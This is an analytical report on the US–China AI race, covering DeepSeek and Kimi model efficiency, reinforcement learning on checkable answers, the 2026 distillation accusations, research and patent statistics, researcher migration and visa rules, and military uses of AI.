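With 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days of training. The calculation is believable, but it covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and all experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the figure doesn't seem to include the cost of training that model either.

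The rental price matters much less than these omissions. At $3 an hour, the run would have cost $8.4 million. If DeepSeek had used ten hours of chip time on experiments for every hour of the final run, the total at $2 an hour would have been over $60 million. So it is a mistake to compare the $5.6 million with an American company's whole research budget, as many people did in January 2025.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

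R1, which DeepSeek released that month, is V3 with further training in reasoning. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped human examples altogether. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics or programming question, and a program checked them by comparing the result with the known answer or by running the code. It gave each answer a reward, r, and then compared the answers to the same question with each other:

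advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answers then have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

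R1-Zero learned to spend longer on difficult problems and to reconsider its first approach, although nobody had shown it how. For R1, DeepSeek added more conventional training, including a stage with about 800,000 selected examples, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. R1 still couldn't use a search engine or a calculator and was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

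This method saves human labour rather than compute. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek wrote that it depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. Developers everywhere now use such methods, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the methods no longer give Chinese labs an advantage.

### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 added

DeepSeek's newer models are even sparser, meaning that they use a smaller share of their parameters at a time.

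| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion lookup memory | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion |

V4's main new idea reduces the computation and memory needed for long texts. Normally, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge far more heavily and use all the results. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that the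 earlier V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

V4.1 Flash goes further, with a main cache that takes up 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than one gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes, nearly the memory of five H800 chips. High-bandwidth memory is what Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get, so this saving matters more in China than in the United States.

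Training has become more efficient too, but DeepSeek has also used more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. By that rule, V4 Pro used three times as much compute as V3. V4.1 Flash used less than half as much as V4 Pro, yet DeepSeek found the two about equal before their final training. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company credited better data as well as the model's design, and said that the final training used no new algorithms.

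Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time and stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers. It also has a new form of attention that needs less memory for long texts. Moonshot said in its launch announcement that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient overall as Kimi K2, its model from the previous year. At the assumed growth rate, that gain is worth eight months, but only if American labs made no progress in the meantime.

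Kimi K3 doesn't look especially efficient from the outside. It beats Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests, but scaling01 thinks Opus 4.8 probably has about 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as Kimi K3. Kimi K3's answers are also long. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compared the cost of running models through the full Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, which was 29 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 percent less than Claude Fable 5, but 3.4 times as much as the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison.

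Efficient design therefore explains how Chinese labs can build models of this size at all, but it explains less of the gap with American labs. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so American labs can benefit from them too, and American labs also have efficient methods that they don't publish. Chinese labs could gain a lasting advantage only if their efficiency improved faster than that of American labs, and nobody outside the companies has shown that this is happening.

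### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker model, called the student, to reproduce the teacher's good answers. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write new exercises for it.

A developer that owns the teacher model can give the student more information to learn from. Suppose the teacher gives "river" a 70 percent chance of being the next word, "stream" 20 percent and "canal" 10 percent. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher outputs, while the owner can train the student on all three percentages. When DeepSeek built V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used their full sets of percentages to train a single model to match them. American labs also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the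 dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, all in breach of its terms. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

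The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). In April the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. It said in a memo that the copies lacked the originals' full abilities but sold for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

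In July, six days after the release of Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy (gHale, 2026, *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*).

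China's Ministry of Commerce denied accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, it called distillation a "neutral technical approach" and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

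The ministry is right that borrowing goes both ways. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

### What American companies have done to stop it

Anthropic now runs programs that look for signs of distillation in its traffic, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill. It has tightened its identity checks and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It also shares warning signs with other labs, though companies have been cautious about sharing because they aren't sure what competition law allows. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) therefore called for official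 guidance. It also described a bill to create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them, which a House committee approved in April.

The defences seem to have had some effect, since they are one reason Z.ai's three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 is late. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models roughly three or four times as large, according to The Business Times. If so, a lab that loses access to distillation can partly make up for it with better engineering.

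### Why distillation's contribution is hard to measure

A clean test of how much distillation helped would be to train the same model twice, with and without the answers from American models. Only the accused companies could run it, and they have no reason to publish the result. The accusers have counted exchanges with American models, which shows how hard the companies tried but not how much they gained. Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but Just Security and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) both note that the public evidence doesn't show how large that part is. Anthropic also uses the accusation to argue for export controls on its competitors.

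If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, only about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. But relatively few good examples can matter a great deal in the last stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges alone equal nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples used in one stage of R1's training.

Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, too late for Moonshot to have used it in most of the training of such a large model. Moonshot could still have used it in the final stages, or used older versions of Claude earlier.

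The Decoder sees Kimi K3's uneven abilities as indirect evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers. Claude refuses advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a model trained this way should be good at ordinary programming and poor at hacking. The British and American testers found this pattern in Kimi K3. However, Kimi K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, and Claude doesn't refuse mathematics problems. A shortage of compute for the hardest skills would explain both results.

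scaling01 looked for a date when progress sped up unnaturally. Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which could be when large-scale distillation began. scaling01 doesn't put much trust in this method, because Chinese labs may simply have worked harder on the skills that the index rewards.

The most useful figure may be DeepSeek's internal estimate that its lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine months without distillation. By that estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. At the assumed growth rate, this could be the whole explanation for how a lab stays close with a compute disadvantage of 3.5 to 1, but less than half of the explanation with a disadvantage of 10 to 1. The estimate is one company's guess, and it reached the public through the press.

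### Why following is cheaper than leading

A follower can also save compute without copying the leader's answers. Suppose one in ten research ideas works. The leader has to run ten experiments to find it, but a follower who knows which one worked can run just one. Often the follower only needs to know that something is possible. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the method secret, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

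This advantage shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there are fewer known results left to copy. A simple model shows the effect. Let the leader advance at speed v and the follower at speed s through its own research. By copying, the follower also closes a share k of the remaining gap each month. The lag then settles at

L = (v − s) / k

With a ninth of the leader's compute, a follower would do its own research at about a third of the leader's speed, by the square-root rule that Parrack's estimates suggest. If copying also closes 13 percent of the gap each month, the lag settles at about five months of progress at the leader's pace. It never reaches zero while the follower's own research is slower than the leader's.

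The model also predicts that the lag would double to ten months if American labs made copying half as effective. If they slowed to half their present speed, it predicts that the lag would shrink to little more than a month, though Chinese progress would slow too. The value of k is a guess, chosen to give a realistic lag, so the model illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it is at work.

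Recent history fits this explanation fairly well. scaling01 identifies two moments in the past five years when progress changed pace: the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and the rise of agentic models with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. American companies were responsible for both. Chinese labs have been more original in saving compute and memory, where shortages gave them the strongest reason to experiment. A follower can also overtake the leader in one field by concentrating on it, as Moonshot has done with web design.

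### Why Chinese labs publish their models

Competition is one reason Chinese companies publish the parameters of models that cost a great deal to make. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), dozens of Chinese companies build capable models, while the American frontier is largely a contest between three. A little-known company with so many rivals needs attention more than secrecy. Publishing a model also helps it reach foreign customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company, because they can run the model themselves. Cursor, the American coding tool, used a Kimi model to build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work, according to Fortune.

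Open release also helps with the compute shortage. When an American cloud company runs Kimi K3 for its customers, it uses its own chips, so Moonshot can keep more of its scarce chips for research. Outside programmers find faults and write software that Moonshot would otherwise have to write itself.

Chinese labs also learn from each other's releases. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a training method Moonshot had helped adapt for large models, and Kimi K3 uses a version of the compressed attention DeepSeek developed. Each lab can therefore skip some experiments the other has already run. US officials worry about this sharing because anything one lab takes from an American model can spread to the others.

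In 2026 some labs showed signs of becoming less open. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters under a more restrictive licence than the one for the accompanying software tools, according to research notes posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing that model, though for safety reasons. ByteDance keeps its best Seed models closed, and Alibaba has usually done the same with the largest versions of its Qwen models.

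Money is a likely reason. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, and Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2. Moonshot charges $15 for Kimi K3, so it has more to lose if another company runs the same model for less. The closer Chinese models get to the frontier, the more their developers can earn by keeping them closed. But if many did, each lab would have to use its own scarce chips to rediscover what other labs already knew.

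## Comparing research output and researchers

American companies started both of the big recent changes in how fast AI models improve, but two events are too few to rank two countries' research. Most comparisons count papers, citations or patents instead. Stanford HAI's AI Index shows China leading the world on some of these counts and the United States on others.

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
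|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, share of world total | 2024 | 7.3 percent | 17.8 percent |
| Citations of AI papers, share of world total | 2024 | 12.6 percent | 20.6 percent |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, share of world total | 2024 | 12.1 percent | 74.2 percent |
| Citations of AI patents in later patents, share of world total | 2010 to 2024 | 52 percent | 30 percent |
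| Notable models | 2025 | 59 | 35 |

### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI measures research output by counting AI papers in computer science, and credits a country with every paper that has at least one author there. The database gives no country for 39 percent of the 2024 papers. Among the rest, China's share is 29 percent and the American share is 12 percent. The United States would match China only if American papers outnumbered Chinese ones among the unlabelled papers by more than a quarter of that group's total, which seems unlikely. The count also covers only papers in English, so it leaves out those published in Chinese.

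Citations show how much other researchers use the work. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China, so the average American paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. European papers do as well as American ones. China still collects more citations in total because it publishes so much more. An Associated Press story on ABC News in September put the United States ahead in research and citations, but that is true only for the average paper.

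The 100 most cited papers of each year are a better guide to influential work. American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI separately counts Hong Kong, which contributed to 15 of the 2024 papers. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, China and Hong Kong together would be ahead of the United States. The 2024 ranking may still change as recent papers gain citations.

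Secrecy probably explains part of the American decline. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, although it now makes over 90 percent of notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how they train their most expensive models, while DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish many of their methods. Researchers can't cite unpublished methods, so these counts miss much of the research in the leading American labs.

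Data on authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submitted papers, provide an independent check. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that American institutions employed 59 percent of sampled authors in 2019 and 42 percent in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11 to 28 percent. At that pace the two countries would have drawn level around 2024, but the data end in 2022. Both sources therefore show an American lead in influential papers that is shrinking quickly.

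Counts for smaller fields can be erratic. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, from ciw.news, reports that the United States led China by 788 to 322 in responsible AI papers at major conferences in 2024, and that China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. The American count fell by exactly half in one year, which looks more like a change in what was counted than the structural shift in Chinese research that the newsletter describes.

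### Patents and notable models

Patents show where inventors seek legal protection, which depends on national rules and incentives as well as on inventions. China received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024 and the United States about 16,000. The gap is much smaller relative to population. China has 7.0 patents per 100,000 people, the United States 4.7, and South Korea 14.3. As recently as 2015, the United States had 43 percent of the world total.

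Inventors cite earlier patents, and analysts treat these citations as a rough sign of influence. The United States is well ahead on this measure. Ten years after publication, 19 percent of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones. But the measure goes back to 2010, which favours the country with more early patents, and inventors everywhere prefer to cite their compatriots. American applications often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese applications seldom cite American ones. Either American inventors make good use of Chinese work or Chinese applicants cite less carefully.

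Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, choosing those that set records, attract many citations or matter historically. It keeps adding models, including old ones. Stanford HAI's April edition listed 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, and its later web version, *Research and Development* (2026), lists 59 and 35, which is nearly the same ratio. The count favors companies that release models often. Alibaba had 11 models and Google had 12 in the April figures, but those totals don't measure how good the models were.

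### Where the important ideas came from

In all of these totals, an idea that changed the field counts for little or no more than a forgettable one. The next table lists work from 2012 to 2025 that changed how most leading developers build or train models.

| Year | Idea | Institution | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep neural network trained on graphics chips, which won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | University of Toronto | Canada |
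| 2014 | Attention, which lets a model weigh the parts of a text that matter for the next word | University of Montreal | Canada |
| 2015 | Residual networks, which made very deep networks trainable | Microsoft Research | Beijing |
| 2017 | The Transformer, the design behind today's language models | Google | California |
| 2017 | Training on people's choices between rival outputs | OpenAI and DeepMind | San Francisco and London |
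| 2020 | GPT-3, a very large text predictor that could pick up a task from a few examples | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| 2024 | o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| 2025 | R1, with a published method for training such reasoning | DeepSeek | Hangzhou |

Residual networks are the most important Chinese entry. Before 2015, adding more layers to an already deep network often made it worse. The Beijing team had each layer compute a correction, F(x), and add it to the layer's input:

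output = x + F(x)

If changing the input wouldn't help, a layer can then learn a correction of zero and pass its input on unchanged. The team used this shortcut to train a network of 152 layers, and Transformers still use it in every layer.

The score depends on the rule. If two countries share an idea, each gets half.

| Rule | US | Canada | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the researchers worked | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
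| Home country of the institution or its owner | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Where they worked, without R1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Where they worked, since 2020 only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Where they worked, plus three ideas that save computing power or memory | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Where they worked, plus two famous applications | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

If the list credited each lab's owner, residual networks would move from China to the United States, because Microsoft ran the lab. If it included only the first demonstration of each idea, it would leave out DeepSeek's R1, because OpenAI's o1 came first. The three efficiency improvements are Google's large mixture-of-experts networks (2017), Stanford's FlashAttention (2022), which computes attention with fewer trips to memory, and DeepSeek's compressed cache (2024). The two applications are DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts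 the shapes of proteins.

The West's share ranges from two thirds to seven eighths, so it leads in ideas under all of these rules. Canada contributes a good part of that share, which a comparison of only the United States and China would miss. The recent entries are the least certain, because nobody knows yet which ideas will last and American labs keep many of theirs secret. There are also only three entries since 2020, and one more Chinese idea would make that period a tie.

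### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems have started to produce research, and in the autumn of 2026 American models solved several well-known open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

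On 24 November OpenAI followed with a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Earlier that month the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on certain problems.

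China's best-known mathematical success of the year came in July, when Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, announced that their systems had scored 100 percent on the International Mathematical Olympiad (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, 2026). That is much easier than settling the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had failed to do for more than 20 years. The organisers of an Olympiad already know the solutions, and seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks (NDTV, *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, 2026).

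The autumn results point to an American lead in research mathematics, which fits Kimi K3's weak score on FrontierMath. It is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from better ideas, because a company with far more chips can also let its model search for longer.

### Where researchers were born, trained and now work

Sheehan and Zhuang use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for country of birth. The 2019 NeurIPS sample had 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers. More of them had earned their first degree in China (29 percent) than in the United States (20 percent). But 56 percent of the Chinese-educated authors were at American institutions and only 37 percent at Chinese ones.

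Among the authors at American institutions, 31 percent had a first degree from the United States and 27 percent had one from China. AI companies don't generally publish their employees' birthplaces, so the 27 percent figure is probably the best public indication of the share of researchers at American labs who were born in China. But it is seven years old, covers universities as well as companies, and misses people who left China before university. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that Chinese researchers still drove important work in American industry and universities despite the Trump administration's crackdown on immigration.

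Most of the Chinese-educated researchers who came to the United States have stayed. The sample included 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

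The ten who went back had a disproportionate influence. One of them was Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot in 2023. If Yang had stayed in Pittsburgh, Kimi K3 might not exist, or it might count as an American model.

A high rate of staying helps the United States less if fewer researchers arrive. Researchers educated in China made up nearly half of the 2022 NeurIPS sample, and the study noted that more of them were remaining in China. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, but the underlying data measure arrivals minus departures, so the fall could partly reflect more people leaving. The data also exclude talent in China, so they are poor evidence about Chinese researchers. The United States still gained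 more people than it lost in 2025.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company that did without Western-trained researchers. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. In the 2025 edition, which Stanford HAI also published, the figure was 111 of 201 (55.2 percent).

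The share could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the 85 missing people stayed in China, to 65 percent, if all of them did. The higher figure is probably closer, because people without a traceable career tend to be junior and have had less time to go abroad.

The core of the team is more international, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese careers. Eighty of the 356 authors had some American affiliation, and this group was the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now live in China. A longer stay in the United States didn't make people more likely to remain, since most of the 13 who had spent at least five years there went home.

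China can train frontier researchers in large numbers without American help, but DeepSeek also benefited from people trained at American universities. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has to deal with both facts, and that persuading more students to stay won't solve the problem of China's ability to train its own researchers.

### American research by Chinese authors, and the reverse

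The labels "Western" and "Chinese" usually refer to where a researcher's employer is based, which can mean little. An American company paid for the work on residual networks, but four researchers with Chinese degrees did it in Beijing. One of them, Kaiming He, later joined MIT. Another, Xiangyu Zhang, became chief scientist of StepFun, one of the six companies that US security agencies accused of distillation in September.

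The Western entries are just as mixed. None of AlexNet's three authors was born in Canada, and six of the Transformer's eight authors were born outside the United States. Which country is ahead depends on whether a discovery is credited to the place that educated its authors or the place that employed them. The employer matters more for predicting which country will have the next good model. The NeurIPS samples favour China as a producer of talented researchers, though it has four times as many people as the United States.

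### Visas and passports

Both governments have made it harder to build a career across the two countries. In September 2025 President Trump raised the fee for sponsoring a new H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, to $100,000. A federal judge struck the fee down about nine months later. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a charge of $103,265 on different legal grounds, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). The administration renewed the blocked fee in September, as Anderson reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

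The August proposal would exempt universities and many non-profit research organisations. The largest AI companies could easily pay $100,000 for a researcher they badly want, so the fee would most affect start-ups and researchers who aren't yet well known.

Those people would face a second obstacle. Foreign graduates usually start work under a scheme called Optional Practical Training, which lets them stay for one to three years. In October the department proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first period and $30,000 for an extension. O'Brien (2026) argues in *Closing America's Front Door* that this would essentially destroy the scheme. O'Brien works for the Institute for Progress, which favours skilled immigration, but much is at stake even if that prediction is too strong, because three quarters of the foreign students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering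 between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the country in 2023.

The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by 4 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, to about 254,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). It was the sixth fall in a row from a peak of 373,000, so the policies of 2025 and 2026 can't be the only cause. The number in fields that matter for AI has probably held up better than the total, because the share studying mathematics and computer science has risen. It is now 23.3 percent, or about 59,000 people, according to 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026).

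China has restricted foreign travel by some AI specialists. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that controls on senior researchers began at DeepSeek early in 2026 and spread to other private companies, which asked top staff to hand in their passports. By May, leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). All of these reports rely on unnamed sources.

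The published rules are broad as well. Since 15 September, the Chinese government has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology or endanger "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said that nobody abroad would know how widely China would apply the rules until it applied them.

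The American fees and the Chinese exit rules both tend to keep a young researcher in Beijing from moving to California. The exit rules may also keep Chinese researchers who already work in California from returning, because anyone who goes home to a senior job could need permission to leave again. China would then keep more of its new graduates but attract fewer people like Yang Zhilin. The 87 percent who stayed in the United States and the DeepSeek authors who went home mostly made their choices before any of these fees or rules existed, so neither study is a reliable guide to what later researchers will do.

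## Judging whether the competition is an arms race

Known spending on military AI is far too small for the AI competition to be an arms race in the strict sense, even though chip bans, exit bans and speeches about winning make it sound like one. However, the armed forces on both sides have begun to use general-purpose models, and two countries can have an accident or an unintended war without being in an arms race by any definition.

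### The tests for an arms race

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a budget test for arms races. By his definition, at least two countries of roughly equal strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical average for spending growth. In an arms race, he held, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. Other scholars use different thresholds, but many also require an unusually fast build-up.

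Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The United States and China are arguably close enough in strength, and watch each other closely enough, to meet that part of the definition, but military AI fails the test because spending on it is too low. Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share is roughly 1 percent.

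AI is such a small share of the military budget that spending on it could hardly cause an arms race by Wallace's measure, however fast it grew. If the rest of the budget rose by 4 percent, AI spending would have to increase sevenfold in one year for the total to grow by 10 percent. This is partly a weakness of the test, which suits battleships and missiles better than software, because the Pentagon can rent a model for a small fraction of what its developer spent on it.

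Total military spending comes closer to the threshold. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027 instead of $1 trillion. That increase would easily pass Wallace's test for the United States, but AI takes up too little of the budget to be the main cause of it.

There is better evidence that the two sides react to each other. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems because, he said, military AI will be a race and "speed wins", as quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. US officials justify chip controls on military grounds, and the controls have probably made China work harder on its own chips. But the Pentagon would probably buy AI even if China had none, because it helps an army sort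 intelligence and plan supplies in any war.

Most AI development has a commercial purpose. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that profit drives the leading companies and that they aren't building weapons. Scharre likewise compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile. But AI can have military uses too, just as engines power tanks. For example, a model that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in an enemy's.

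"Security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race". The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term in 1978 for cases in which one state's steps to make itself safer make others less safe. Suppose one army lets software decide when to fire because software is faster. Its rival may then feel it has to automate too, and both could end up with forces that fight faster than their political leaders can follow. Scharre compares this to the "flash crashes" that automated trading has helped cause in financial markets. But no one has the power to halt both armies the way regulators can halt trading.

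### China's military and commercial models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its requests to suppliers, which give outsiders some idea of what it wants to buy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, and its *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) examines China's rapid push to bring AI into its armed forces. The requests don't show whether the technology works, and they end just before DeepSeek released R1.

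*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, cites CSET's finding that the PLA increasingly uses models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. At least some units have started using them for intelligence work. In CSET's data for 2023 and 2024, 70 percent of the organisations that won AI-related contracts were non-traditional suppliers that did not report being state-owned. Beihang University, an important research partner of the PLA, has applied for patents on using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms.

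Remler considers Chinese models good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use. This judgement relies heavily on programming tests. In one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 56 percent, against 54 percent for GPT-5.2 and 65 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests are indirect evidence, because a model that repairs software well can still be bad at telling a missile launcher from a lorry.

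Putting such models into weapons is harder. Large models need more computing power than onboard computers can supply, and a missile moves too fast to wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Jamming and damaged sensors add to the difficulty. Remler regards these as engineering problems that smaller, distilled models could help solve.

*Red Lines* also objects to measuring danger by the gap between the countries, because a Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States even if an American model is better at it. That seems right, and it means that even a long Chinese lag should reassure nobody once Chinese models have such dangerous capabilities. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* discounts the gap for a different reason. Armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months has almost no military value.

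### The Pentagon's models and what remains secret

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 tries to remove that delay by calling for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If the Pentagon managed this, an American lead of several months would matter more than The Cipher Brief suggests, though officers would still need time to learn what the models get wrong.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It has also made the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, a formal programme of record, according to CSET. That status generally gives a system a lasting place in the budget. Claude reportedly helped with targeting during the American strikes on Iran in 2026. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Remler.

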